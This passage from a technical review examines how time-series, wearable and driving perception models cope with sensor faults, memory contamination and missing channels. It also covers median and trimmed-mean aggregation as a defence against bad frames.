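| 100% | 10 m/s or more | 5 m/s or more | Other channels only |

If the speed sensor is stuck for 10% of the window, a model that relies on average speed is almost unaffected, and one that needs the current speed could extrapolate from the slowdown in the healthy readings. If the sensor is stuck for the whole window, it shows a plausible constant speed, and only other channels, such as brake pressure, can show that the car is slowing. If none of them responds to braking or speed, the model cannot correct the error.

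The position of the fault matters too. If the channel was stuck for the first five readings and then recovered, the latest speed is correct.

### One faulty channel for the whole window

Brandt and colleagues' benchmark, MuViS-C, tests the case where the other channels have to compensate. It covers virtual sensing, the estimation of an unmeasured quantity from other sensors, as in the tyre example. Its nine datasets include heart rate, battery charge, air pollution and the sideways speed of racing cars. The windows have 20 to 512 readings and 6 to 33 channels.

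Brandt and colleagues standardise every channel to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each test then applies one of ten faults to a single channel: a constant offset, noise, outliers, a stuck value, two kinds of scaling, two kinds of drift, or two kinds of trimming, which compresses or cuts off extreme values. They repeat each test at 20 severities and set the maximum perturbation scale to 3, so an offset at full severity shifts a channel by three standard deviations.

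The table combines the nine datasets. Error growth is a model's average error under faults divided by its error on clean data. The other columns compare each model's error with the best model's error on each dataset, so a value of 1 would mean the model was the best on all nine. TST is a transformer, a network that learns how much weight to give each moment in the window.

| Model | Clean error | Error growth under faults | Error under faults | Error with the faulty channel replaced by its average |
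|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.89 | 1.40 | 1.71 | 1.66 |
| xLSTM-Mixer (recurrent) | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| TST | 1.33 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.40 |
| ModernTCN (convolutional) | 1.03 | 2.11 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| TST, adversarial training | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| TST, channel dropout | 1.69 | 1.48 | 1.62 | 1.07 |
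| TST, fault pretraining | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.19 |

ModernTCN is the most accurate model on clean data, but its error more than doubles under faults. The tree models have the lowest absolute errors under faults, closely followed by xLSTM-Mixer. One likely reason for the trees' robustness, which MuViS-C does not test, is that a decision tree only checks whether a reading is above or below a threshold, so a wildly wrong reading has no more effect than one just past the threshold.

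#### Which faults hurt most

On average across the nine models, a stuck value raised the error by 92%, a constant offset by 81%, linear drift and noise by 55% each, and outliers by 19%. The mildest fault, soft trimming, raised it by 7%.

At equal severity, an offset and noise have the same mean squared size, but only the noise can average out, so seven of the nine models did worse under the offset than under the noise. The exceptions were the transformers trained with channel dropout and fault pretraining.

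Outliers have a small effect partly because they corrupt at most 30% of the readings in a channel, which leaves most of the window intact. They also add much less total disturbance than noise or an offset does.

#### Which training helped

Brandt and colleagues applied three robustness methods to TST. Adversarial training makes small changes to the training data, computed to maximize the model's error. Channel dropout blanks random channels during training. Fault pretraining first trains the network to reconstruct healthy signals from faulty ones, then trains only a final layer to produce the estimate.

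Adversarial training, fault pretraining and channel dropout all reduced error growth but raised the error on clean data. Adversarial training had the lowest error growth of any model, but its absolute error under faults was only 3% lower than plain TST's. Fault pretraining's was 11% lower, and channel dropout's was 10% higher. Fault pretraining had an advantage in this test because it trains the model on offsets, noise and blanked readings, which closely resemble some of the test faults.

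Channel dropout is much more useful if a separate detector finds the faulty channel and the system replaces its readings with the channel's average value. The transformer trained with channel dropout then has the lowest error of all nine models, only 3% above its own clean level, while plain TST's error grows by 72%. The other channels evidently contain most of the information this model would have used from the missing one, but a model that always had every channel in training does not learn to use them that way.

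A model whose error grows little when a sensor fails can still be inaccurate. On heart rate, the channel-dropout model has a typical error of 12.1 beats per minute with all sensors working and 13.2 with one channel replaced. ModernTCN's error rises more, from 2.4 to 8.2, but it is still more accurate with a channel replaced than the channel-dropout model is with all sensors working. Replacing a faulty channel can also discard useful evidence. ModernTCN's average error was only 5.3 with the faults left in place, probably because a shifted or scaled pulse signal still shows the heartbeat.

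The number of channels is a poor guide to redundancy. Most models lost about 1% or less on the chemical-plant dataset, which has 33 channels, but XGBoost had little accuracy to lose there, because even on clean data its error was only 24% below that of always guessing the average.

### Frozen channels and gaps in forecasting

SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues' forecasting benchmark, includes faults that affect several channels at once. Its models receive 96 hourly readings. They predict one quantity six hours ahead for Beijing air pollution and wind turbine output, and every channel 96 hours ahead for an electrical transformer and road traffic.

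Four of the eight fault scenarios change the values, through an offset, reduced amplitude, noise or a single spike. Two others stretch or compress time within half of the window. In the seventh, channels freeze. At the highest severity, a frozen channel keeps only the oldest reading in the window and repeats it for the other 95 hours. These seven faults affect between one channel and half of the channels, depending on severity. The eighth is a gap across all channels, which can cover about half of the window.

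The next table shows the mean squared error on clean data and under each model's own worst scenario.

| Dataset | Best model on clean data | Clean → worst fault | Best model under worst fault | Clean → worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | GRU | 0.281 → 0.352 | GRU | 0.281 → 0.352 |
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN | 0.336 → 0.397 | GRU | 0.346 → 0.368 |
| Electrical transformer | PatchTST | 0.431 → 0.566 | DLinear | 0.438 → 0.548 |
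| Road traffic | PatchTST | 0.453 → 0.759 | ModernTCN | 0.575 → 0.728 |

On three of the four datasets, the best model on clean data is not the best under faults. Some of these reversals depend on how severe the faults are. When Windmann and colleagues gave mild faults more weight, PatchTST regained the lead on road traffic, and ModernTCN moved 0.001 ahead of GRU on the wind turbine.

Noise was usually the worst fault for the air pollution and wind turbine datasets, and frozen channels or gaps were the worst for the other two. The choice of prediction target explains at least part of this difference. When the models predicted only the electrical transformer's oil temperature instead of all seven channels, with the same inputs and 96-hour forecast, every model's worst fault changed from a freeze or gap to noise or reduced amplitude. Oil temperature may change slowly enough for an old reading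 to remain a good guide.

#### Most of these faults have ended before the forecast

Windmann and colleagues place each freeze or gap at a random position in the window. A fault lasting L readings can start at 96 − L positions, and only one of them makes it reach the latest reading. A 48-hour gap therefore has a 1 in 48 chance of reaching it. Averaged over all severities, about 5% of frozen channels are still frozen when the model makes its forecast, and about 1.5% of gaps are still open.

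The benchmark therefore mostly tests recovery from a past fault. In practice, a forecaster must also work while a sensor is still frozen, when its latest reading is always wrong or out of date. I expect larger losses in that case, especially for forecasts a few hours ahead.

#### A forecaster that uses one reading

On the air-pollution and wind-turbine datasets, one of the reference models repeats the latest value of the target, which makes it a single-frame model. Noise raised its error on the wind-turbine dataset from 0.389 to 0.514, an increase of 0.125. The errors of the five windowed models trained on that dataset rose by 0.022 to 0.090 under their worst faults.

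The result for air pollution was mixed. The last-value forecaster's error rose by 0.124, but three of the five trained models had larger increases. Under noise, DLinear had a higher error than the last-value forecaster (0.536 against 0.477), despite using 96 times as many time steps. A windowed model can average out noise, but it also uses channels that the last-value forecaster ignores, so it is exposed to more faults. These results do not separate the two effects.

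#### When a flat line looks normal

Chronos-2 is a large forecasting model that works on new data without further training. Its error grew more than any other tested model's on the electrical-transformer and traffic datasets. On traffic, frozen channels raised its error from 0.602 to 1.150. Windmann and colleagues suggest that the model has to infer from context whether a flat line means a failed sensor or a steady process, because nothing in its input marks the failure.

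RevIN, a common preprocessing step, can also make models more vulnerable. It rescales each channel using the channel's average and spread within the current window, then reverses the scaling in the forecast. RevIN lowered error on clean data for the electrical-transformer and traffic datasets but increased error growth under the worst fault on all four datasets. A frozen stretch changes the window's average and spread, so rescaling may distort even the healthy readings in that channel. Adversarial training reduced error growth for air pollution and the wind turbine, did not change it for the electrical transformer and slightly increased it for traffic.

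### Missing sensors on the body

Wearable devices regularly produce both kinds of gap. A sensor that switches off to save power leaves a gap in its own channels, whereas taking off the device interrupts all channels at once. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy et al., 2025) describes 1.6 million day-long recordings from devices with five sensors. None was complete, and on average 49% of the data was missing. Earlier models for wearables mostly used windows of under a minute, so researchers could discard incomplete ones. They can't do that with day-long windows if every day has gaps.

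*Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) has the clearest design for comparing missing time with missing channels. Its main test uses Opportunity, a dataset with 19 sensor units on the body, 113 channels and one-second windows. Fan and colleagues removed data in five patterns and trained every model on the same kinds of gap. The table gives macro-F1 scores with 30% of the data missing. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100, combines missed and false detections, and counts every activity equally. MCSTN, the network Fan and colleagues designed, receives a flag for each missing value.

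| Missing data | Transformer | MCSTN | MCSTN without flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Scattered readings | 84.0 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| Blocks of time | 83.4 | 92.7 | 92.5 |
| Single measurement axes | 77.2 | 90.3 | 86.0 |
| One type of sensor within a unit | 78.1 | 91.6 | 83.2 |
| Whole sensor units | 79.9 | 90.3 | 90.2 |

The Transformer lost about 2 points when readings were missing for part of the window, and 6 to 8 when channels were missing throughout. For these activities, a channel's own readings at other moments were evidently a better substitute for missing data than readings from other channels. But the temporary gaps affect only selected channels, types of sensor or units, so the model can fill them using both readings from other moments and the remaining channels. Unlike the gaps in SensorFault-Bench, they never remove all channels at once, so they do not measure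 redundancy across time alone.

Missing-data flags mattered most when a unit lost only some of its channels. Fan and colleagues fill missing entries with zero, which is also a normal reading after standardisation. When a whole unit fails, all its channels are zero at once, and the model can probably recognise that pattern without a flag.

MCSTN's losses were not always smaller on datasets with more sensors. Averaged over the faults, it lost 2.3 points on a dataset recorded with a single device in a pocket, 0.6 on one with three sensor units and 2.0 on Opportunity, which has more units than either. The datasets also differ in activities, window length and applicable faults, so the number of units is only one possible explanation.

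Opportunity also has real gaps, which Fan and colleagues had filled by interpolation for the main test. When they left these gaps in and retrained the models, MCSTN's score fell by 2.2 points, while the score of DeepConvLSTM, an older network, fell by 6.4. Interpolation draws a line between the readings before and after a gap, so a live system could not use it until the sensor had recovered. Scores based on interpolated recordings may therefore overstate how well a model would perform in live use.

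Another way to use redundancy across channels is to give each device its own model and combine their outputs. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025) does this to classify sports exercises, and losing any one device lowered the ensemble's macro-F1 by less than 0.9 points.

Extra sensors can help even if they are present only during training. *ActivityNarrated* (2026) tested models that match sensor data to written descriptions of activities. With only a wrist sensor at test time, a model trained on wrist data alone ranked the right description first in 17.2% of cases, compared with 29.8% for a model trained with sensors at 15 body positions. Adding head and thigh sensors at test time raised this only to 31.8%, so most of the benefit came from what the model had learned about the wrist signal during training.

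## When memory carries the fault forward

A model with a recurrent memory may keep information from a corrupted frame indefinitely, while one with a sliding window eventually drops every frame it receives. The recurrent memory is contaminated if that information biases later estimates, even after the sensor has recovered. Xie and colleagues suspected such contamination in BEVFormer, whose feature error grew from one corrupted frame to the next. How much contamination harms later estimates depends on how quickly the memory fades and how heavily the model relies on it.

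### How long a bad frame can last

In a recurrent memory, h(t) = g(h(t − 1), y(t)), the update rule g determines how long a black frame's effect lasts. Imagine two copies of one model that receive the same video, except that one copy gets a black frame at time t. Afterwards both receive the same clean frames. Suppose every update shrinks the difference between two memories to at most a fraction L of what it was, with L below 1. After k clean frames, the memories h and h′ then satisfy

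‖h(t + k) − h′(t + k)‖ ≤ Lᵏ · ‖h(t) − h′(t)‖.

If L is 0.9, less than 1% of the difference remains after 44 frames, or 4.4 seconds at ten frames a second. If no such L exists, the black frame's effect may never fade.

Ordinary training doesn't ensure that this condition holds. In *Diagnosing and Preventing Instabilities in Recurrent Video Processing*, Tanay, Sootla and colleagues (2020) ran a recurrent network that removes noise from video on four clips of 1,600 frames. It worked well for between 200 and 1,500 frames, then its output broke down into coloured blotches and never recovered. The clips had no sensor fault beyond the noise the network was meant to remove. Such networks usually train on clips of ten frames or fewer, so training doesn't penalise errors that take hundreds of frames to build up. However, three of six other recurrent networks stayed stable through two and a half hours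 of video.

Forcing a memory to fade reduces its benefit. One of the unstable networks scored 34.35 decibels on the first frame of a clip, when its memory was empty, and 35.74 on the seventh (higher is better), so memory added about 1.4 decibels. Tanay and colleagues made the network stable by limiting its weights so that L had to be below 1, which preserved about 70% of that gain. A looser limit, which doesn't guarantee stability but worked in their tests, preserved about 90%. Shrinking the memory at every step until the network became stable preserved only about 20%.

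### Trackers that store their own output

A memory can have a fixed length and still carry an error forward indefinitely, as can happen in SAM 2, a widely used model that follows an object through a video. *SENTRY* (2026) describes SAM 2 as permanently storing the first frame, in which a user marks the object, and keeping a short queue of recent frames from which the oldest drops out. Each entry in the queue combines an image with the outline that SAM 2 predicted for it, and that prediction depended on earlier entries. A wrong outline can therefore cause another before it leaves the queue.

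Even a brief obstruction can cause lasting errors. *TinySAM 2* (2026) points out that when something hides the object, the memory queue fills with frames that don't contain it, and the tracker may lose the object permanently. It therefore stores a frame only if the model predicts that its outline of the object overlaps the true one by more than 0.5. A filter that relies on the model's own confidence can't exclude frames where the model is confident but wrong. *Rethinking Memory Design in SAM-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) also finds that storing every new frame lets errors accumulate, and that more selective memories are more stable over long videos.

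A single bad entry in memory can make a tracker lose an object even when every image is fine. *SAM3RL* (2026) reports a software bug in SAM 3, the successor to SAM 2, that sometimes made the program read the user's marking before it had finished copying it. The program then stored leftover data from the previous video as the first frame. SAM 3 never replaces that frame in long-term tracking, so it lost the object from the next frame onwards. Fixing the bug raised one of SAM 3's benchmark scores from 71.4 to 77.1.

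The damage is smaller if the stored memory remains intact. Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, let SAM 2 build a normal memory, then gave it another object's memory to read at a single frame. Its score at that frame, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.926 to 0.182. An empty memory gave 0.173, so the wrong memory was no worse than none. In a harder test, where the object had just reappeared, the score fell from 0.459 to 0.000. It partly recovered over the following frames, once SAM 2 was reading its own memory again, whereas with the SAM 3 bug there was no correct first frame to return to.

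### Corrupting the past or the present

Trackers depend on memory more than most perception models do, because only the memory identifies the object to follow. For a driving model, the current frame usually contains most of what it needs. *OccStress* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much corrupted history harms models that forecast 3D occupancy. These models divide the space around a car into a grid of small cells and label each one as free or as part of a vehicle, a building, the road and so on. They predict the next three seconds from the current labelled grid, called an occupancy state, and up to four past ones, half a second apart.

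Some of the errors came from corrupted camera images or laser scans, which a separate model had converted into occupancy states. Others came from direct edits to correct states, such as wrong labels, missing regions or a shift in position. Zheng and colleagues placed the errors in three ways:

- Current only: the latest state is wrong and all past states are clean, as at the start of a fault.
- Recent burst: the latest state and the one before it are wrong.
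- History only: all past states are wrong and the latest is clean, as when a sensor has just recovered.

The table gives mIoU, on a scale of 0 to 100, for five forecasting models on the nuScenes data, averaged over the sources of error. The clean row gives the corresponding average without corruption.

| | OccWorld | DOME | COME | I²-World | GenieDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.81 | 18.72 | 23.22 | 26.17 | 27.92 |
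| Current only | 11.07 | 15.55 | 20.70 | 22.46 | 24.32 |
| Recent burst | 11.13 | 15.11 | 20.40 | 22.46 | 24.24 |
| History only | 11.85 | 17.47 | 22.45 | 25.96 | 27.66 |

Corrupted history alone did the least harm to all five models, even though it involved three or four wrong states instead of one or two. It also did the least harm in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was OccWorld on data from the CARLA driving simulator, where the three scores were within 0.1 of each other and the test covered only three scenes.

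Zheng and colleagues also corrupted one state at a time, varying only its position in the sequence. Corrupting the current state lowered the models' scores by 17% to 23%. Corrupting the earliest state that all five models use, from 1.5 seconds earlier, lowered them by 0.1% to 1.2%.

#### Little contamination, but little rescue

Under the heaviest simulated fog in the laser scans, I²-World scored only slightly lower when all its past states were corrupted (20.45) than on clean scans (21.44). With one good state, it recovered almost completely.

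These results suggest that clean past scans do little to make up for a degraded current one. When the same fog affected only the current scan, I²-World scored 6.48, even though it had four states from clean scans. The latest was only half a second old, and most of the buildings and parked cars in them must still have been there. The recent-burst scores also support this interpretation. If the models were using past states to correct the current one, losing the newest clean state should lower their scores noticeably, but on nuScenes the drop was at most 0.44.

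Both results follow if the models rely mostly on the current state. As a rough picture, suppose a model computes

estimate = (1 − w) · present + w · past.

When a model gives weight w to past evidence and 1 − w to present evidence, errors in each enter its output with those same weights. A small w protects the output from past errors but also prevents good past evidence from correcting a present fault. It is reasonable for training on clean recordings to produce a small w, because in those recordings the latest state is nearly always the best guide to the next few seconds.

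SparseWorld-TC, which forecasts directly from camera images, behaved differently. On nuScenes, it scored 13.18 with clean images, 12.44 with the current images corrupted, 11.79 with a recent burst of corruption and 10.99 with corrupted history. Corrupting the history lowered its score by 17%, compared with only 6% for the current images. If the model uses four past frames, its score fell by 0.74, 0.70 and 0.55 per corrupted frame in the three conditions, as one would expect if it relies on all its frames about equally. On the other two datasets, where Zheng and colleagues used it without retraining, corrupted history was the least harmful condition, but its clean scores were below 5.

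The type of error matters too. DOME was unusually sensitive to shifts in position. When the shifts affected only its past states, its score fell from 26.75 to 20.19.

Training on corrupted states did not help I²-World use its history better. Zheng and colleagues trained it further on a mixture of 60% clean and 40% corrupted sequences, always with the correct future as the target. Its scores fell by 0.05 to 1.26 points on the three kinds of direct edit they reported. The run was short, so longer training or a different design might still work. *RESBev* (2026) reports that predicting the present from past frames worked better than mixing those frames with a corrupted present.

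#### What the test leaves out

The deliberate edits were harsher than the mistakes occupancy models make on clean sensor data. When Zheng and colleagues inserted real mistakes of this kind instead, I²-World lost 1.2 to 8.8 points if the mistakes were in the current state and less than 0.2 points if they were in the history. Bad episodes typically lasted two to four frames, or one to two seconds, so the two-frame burst is at the short end of the typical range.

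A more important limit is that the five forecasters receive a short list of states and keep no memory from one forecast to the next. In the history-only test, the current state also comes from a run on clean sensor data, so any memory in the model that produced it is clean. The experiment therefore measures contamination within a short window of states and cannot show whether errors build up in memory kept for a whole drive, as Xie and colleagues suspected in BEVFormer.

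### Gains that do not come from history

Temporal modules improve accuracy on clean data even if these forecasters make little use of their history, partly because the modules also add network layers and processing steps. These additions can help regardless of what the past frames contain.

Zheng and colleagues tested this in I²-World, which compresses each occupancy state into a compact code before forecasting. The code has slots for past states, aligned with the car's current position. They filled these slots with copies of the present and measured how well the network rebuilt the current state. It scored 81.88 with the real history, 83.42 with copies of the present, and 83.56 and 83.82 with increasingly smoothed copies, so the slots evidently improved the result without holding any history. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to smoothing and partly to extra capacity, but 1.54 of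 the 1.94 points came from copies with no added smoothing. The test covers only rebuilding the present, where copies of the present are naturally useful, and a forecaster could not use them to work out how fast a van is moving.

Tiwari and colleagues found a similar effect in models that predict what a camera will record when it returns to a place. On one dataset, memory reduced the prediction error from 0.851 to 0.456. Replacing the retrieved memory with one from a different scene kept 93% of this improvement, and replacing it with the average of all memories from training kept all of it. On another dataset, the average kept about 70% of the improvement, but that figure comes from only two recordings.

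The improvement disappeared when Tiwari and colleagues moved the substitute away from anything the model had stored in training. They suggest that memory helps such models mainly by bringing their internal features back into a familiar range. If so, a plausible but wrong memory, such as one from a frozen camera, would do little harm, while a memory full of black frames might remove the benefit. Tiwari and colleagues did not test sensor faults, so this is only a prediction. Their method would also be useful for testing the detectors discussed earlier, because a higher score with history switched on does not show that the content of past frames caused the improvement.

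### When every camera goes blank

*ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which memory helps until the sensors fail completely. The system maps the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around a car, using the car's cameras and a stored satellite image of the same place. The satellite image is available even if every camera fails, as long as the car's location is known.

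ReSMap turns each source into its own map of features, F_cam and F_sat. For every position x on these maps, it estimates how likely each type of road element is, and takes the highest probability as its confidence in that source, r_cam(x) or r_sat(x). The fused map is the weighted average

F(x) = [r_cam(x) · F_cam(x) + r_sat(x) · F_sat(x)] / [r_cam(x) + r_sat(x)].

If the confidences are 0.7 for the cameras and 0.5 for the satellite image, the camera features get 58% of the weight. If a blank image reduces camera confidence to 0.2, they get 29%. This rule worked much better under failure than a learned mixing method called cross-attention. With all cameras blank, the fused map's accuracy (mIoU) fell from 53.5 to 40.3 with confidence weighting, and from 45.5 to 0.9 with cross-attention. A final stage then processes the camera, satellite and fused maps separately and combines the results with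 learned weights.

Kim and colleagues built a single-frame version and a version with memory. The second keeps a short queue of past camera maps, aligns them with the car's current position and merges them with the current camera map. The satellite branch has no memory. The table gives mAP, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2.

| | Clean | Front camera blank | Three front cameras blank | All cameras blank |
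|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, single-frame | 47.3 | 44.2 | 42.6 | 40.1 |
| nuScenes, with memory | 54.9 | 50.3 | 45.1 | 32.9 |
| Argoverse 2, single-frame | 67.4 | 63.5 | 57.1 | 46.9 |
| Argoverse 2, with memory | 75.8 | 71.2 | 58.5 | 30.9 |

On nuScenes, memory raises the score by 7.6 points on clean input, 6.1 with one camera blank and 2.5 with three blank. With all six blank, it lowers the score by 7.2 points. Argoverse 2 shows the same pattern, with a larger loss when every camera is blank. In another nuScenes test, where the training and test drives shared some roads, the version with memory already scored lower with three cameras blank, at 77.9 against 80.3 without memory.

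When every camera is blank, both versions have only the satellite image as evidence, but the version with memory does worse.

#### Contamination or reliance on the cameras

Kim and colleagues blame the queue, because features from blank images enter it and mix with features from the next blank image. The camera branch soon has corrupted features from both past and current images. As evidence, they report average confidence at places where the cameras normally find road elements.

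| | With memory | Single-frame |
|---|---|---|
| Camera confidence, clean | 0.751 | 0.686 |
| Camera confidence, all cameras blank | 0.166 | 0.278 |
| Satellite confidence, both conditions | 0.473 | 0.456 |
| Confidence in the fused map, clean | 0.678 | 0.545 |
| Confidence in the fused map, all cameras blank | 0.437 | 0.445 |

Camera confidence falls further with memory, but the fusion rule relies on low confidence to reduce a blank camera's weight. These averages imply that the cameras' share of the fused map falls from 61% to 26% with memory and from 60% to 38% without it. The version with memory shifts more weight to the satellite image, which should help. Confidence in the fused map ends up almost the same in both versions. With only the front camera blank, the version with memory produced the better map even though its camera confidence was lower, at 0.497 compared with 0.553 without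 memory.

Kim and colleagues' second reason is that the version with memory relies more on its cameras when they work, so it loses more when they fail. Another of their experiments supports this. Before they tuned its settings, the version with memory scored 53.0 on clean input and 36.0 with all cameras blank. After tuning, it scored 54.9 and 32.9. Tuning seems to have increased its reliance on the cameras, and about 3 points of the final loss came with the tuning. Contamination may account for some of the rest, perhaps through the final stage, which still reads the camera map directly.

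The cameras never recover in this experiment, so the results cannot show whether the memory would stay contaminated once they did. Switching the cameras back on partway through a drive would help separate the two explanations. The map should improve with the first good images if the problem is reliance on the cameras, but stay poor until the blank features have left the queue if the problem is contamination.

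Memory helped when the fault was in the satellite images instead. Kim and colleagues replaced a fifth of these images with the one from the previous or next moment, as might happen if the car's position estimate arrived late. The version with memory lost 6.0% of its score, compared with 8.9% for the single-frame version.

### One bad frame, ten bad frames and a permanent fault

Suppose a van stays 40 metres ahead of a car whose laser scanner delivers ten frames a second. When the scanner is faulty, it reads 10 metres too far. One system takes the mean of the last ten frames. Another has a fading memory:

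h(t) = 0.8 · h(t − 1) + 0.2 · y(t).

A third system's memory never fades. It tracks how far the car has travelled by adding up speed readings. Its faulty speed sensor reads 10 metres per second too high, which adds 1 metre of error per frame. The table shows the error in each system's estimate.

| | Window of ten frames | Fading memory | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad frame | 1 m for ten frames, then none | 2 m at first, 0.2 m after ten clean frames | 1 m from then on |
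| Ten bad frames | Rises to 10 m, none after ten clean frames | Rises to 8.9 m, 1.0 m after ten clean frames | 10 m from then on |
| Permanent fault | 10 m from the tenth bad frame on | Approaches 10 m | Grows by 1 m per frame |

A single-frame system would be wrong by 10 metres during one bad frame and correct immediately afterwards. The window and the fading memory spread that error over successive estimates, whose errors still add up to 10 metres. Spreading the error is useful if the car can tolerate an error of 1 metre for a second but would brake or swerve at a sudden jump of 10 metres.

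With ten bad frames, the window loses this advantage. Its error reaches the full 10 metres and takes another second to disappear after the scanner recovers, and during that second it is less accurate than a single-frame system. Under a permanent fault, the window and the fading memory only delay the full error by about a second. A learned memory can do worse, as ReSMap did with all its cameras blank. A tracker that stores its own output may not follow any of these smooth curves, because one bad frame can leave it unaffected or make it lose the van permanently.

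Clearing the memory when the scanner recovers would immediately remove the remaining error from the window and the fading memory. But Tanay and colleagues point out that after such a reset, the model starts again from single-frame performance and has to rebuild its memory. Resetting the running total would erase the correct part of the distance along with the error, so the car would also need a position from another source, such as satellite navigation, to start again.

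## Aggregates that tolerate a minority of bad frames

A mean spreads the error of one bad frame over every estimate whose window includes it, as in the example of the faulty laser scanner. Other ways of combining the same frames can exclude almost all of that error if most of the frames are good.

### The breakdown point

Suppose a parked van is 10 metres from a stationary car. The car's last seven frames give distances of 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2, 9.8, 0 and 0 metres. The zeros are from frames in which the scanner failed. The mean is 7.1 metres, while the median, the middle value when all seven are sorted, is 9.9 metres.

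A trimmed mean is a compromise between the two. It discards the k lowest and k highest values and averages the rest. The table shows what happens if the scanner also fails in the frame that read 10.1, and then in the one that read 9.9.

| Zeros among the seven | Mean | Trimmed mean, k = 1 | Trimmed mean, k = 2 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Three | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
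| Four | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0 |

The breakdown point of an aggregate is the share of its inputs that can be arbitrarily wrong before they can drive the result arbitrarily far off. For the mean it is 0, because a single wild value can drag the mean anywhere. For the trimmed mean it is k/n, and for the median of n values it is

⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ / n,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The median of seven values therefore tolerates three bad ones. The median of eight also tolerates only three, because with four bad values it averages the two in the middle, and one of those may be bad. Published figures can differ by one frame. As Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, explain, some authors count the most bad values an aggregate survives (three of seven) and others the fewest that break it (four of seven).

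While the bad values are in the minority, the median lies between the lowest and the highest good value, however large the errors are. With q bad values, at least one of the q + 1 lowest values must be good, so the (q + 1)th lowest value is no lower than the lowest good one. The median is in that position or a higher one, so it is no lower either. The same argument, counting from the highest value, gives the upper limit.

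When bad values outnumber good ones, this tolerance becomes a disadvantage. In the last row of the table, the median is the worst of the four aggregates and the plain mean is the best.

No aggregate can reach a breakdown point of one half if adding any distance to every input adds the same distance to the result. Suppose that six frames give 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 40.1, 39.9 and 40.0 metres. Either group of three could be the bad one, and there is no way to tell which from the numbers alone. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, prove a general form of this limit and point out that prior knowledge can overcome it. For example, a car's software can discard every reading that puts a van 0 metres away, however many there are, because the van cannot be that close. But a high breakdown point does not guarantee a small error. Forcing every result into the range from 1 to 100 metres raises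 the breakdown point to 1, since no result can then be arbitrarily far off, yet the result could still be wrong by 90 metres.

For a yes-or-no question, a majority vote is the median of ones and zeros. A vote tolerates fewer bad frames than a median of distances, because mistakes from good frames count towards the same limit. If each good frame is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a vote over seven good frames is right 99.7% of the time. If a fault makes two of the seven always wrong, at least four of the other five have to be right, and the accuracy falls to 91.9%. With three always wrong, it falls to 65.6%, even though the bad frames are still a minority.

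### What the guarantee requires

A median tolerates bad estimates only while they make up less than half of its inputs, and one bad frame can spoil several estimates. If each estimate uses a ten-frame window, for example, one black frame affects ten successive estimates, so a median over seven of them may have only bad inputs. A contaminated memory causes the same problem. The median works best when each estimate depends on a different frame.

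All the estimates also have to refer to the same moment. If the car approaches the van at 10 metres per second, seven perfect frames might give 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10 metres. Their median is 13, which was the correct distance three frames ago. Before taking the median, the system has to update the old distances, for instance by subtracting how far the car has travelled since each frame.

Aggregates such as the median help only when the errors are confined to the bad frames. A constant offset in every frame shifts the median and the mean by the same amount. Jiang (2026) proves in *Median Temporal Ensembling* that this holds for every aggregate whose output shifts by the same amount as its inputs. Checking whether the frames agree doesn't detect the offset, because the differences between frames stay the same.

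Under these conditions, the median's response to a fault depends on how long the fault lasts. In the earlier example, the van stays 40 metres ahead and the faulty scanner reads 10 metres too far. With a window of ten frames, a burst of up to four bad frames does not affect the median, whereas the mean would be off by up to 4 metres. If the fault continues, the median is off by 5 metres at the fifth bad frame, when half the window is bad, and by the full 10 metres from the sixth. A permanent fault therefore gets through after about half a second, and more abruptly than with the mean.

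### The price when every frame is good

The median is less precise than the mean on clean data, because it depends on the order of the values and largely ignores how far apart they are. Park and colleagues simulated ten million samples of each size up to 100, with independent, normally distributed errors. In samples of seven, the variance of the median was 1.47 times that of the mean. The ratio approaches π/2, or about 1.57, as samples get larger. A median of seven clean frames is about as precise as a mean of 4.8.

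The Hodges–Lehmann estimate averages the values in pairs and takes the median of those averages. Its variance is lower than the plain median's, and with seven values it is only 6% to 8% above the mean's. But it tolerates only one or two bad values, depending on whether each value is also paired with itself, while the plain median tolerates three.

Using a median instead of a mean raises the total error by a smaller proportion when the frames share an error, as they often do in practice. In the earlier fleet of scanners, each with its own constant offset, the mean of ten frames had an expected squared error of 4.1, of which 4 came from the offset. A median of the same ten frames would raise the total only to about 4.14, because it affects only the remaining 0.1, the part that averaging can reduce.

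### A robot that takes the median of its plans

Jiang tested the median on simulated robots that already combine several predictions for each moment. Many robot policies (models that turn camera images into movements) predict a short sequence of actions each time they receive new images. In the main setup, the policy uses the two latest observations to predict actions for up to 15 time steps, starting with the current one. It makes a new prediction every two steps, so seven or eight predictions cover almost every step. The predictions for step 100, for example, are made at steps 86, 88 and so on up to 100. Each observation is used in only one prediction, so a bad frame spoils only one.

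Temporal ensembling, the usual way to combine these predictions, takes an average that gives slightly less weight to older ones. With the standard setting, the oldest of eight predictions gets 93% of the weight of the newest, so the result is nearly a plain mean. Jiang replaced the average with the median of each component of the action, such as left-right movement, which takes one line of code and no retraining.

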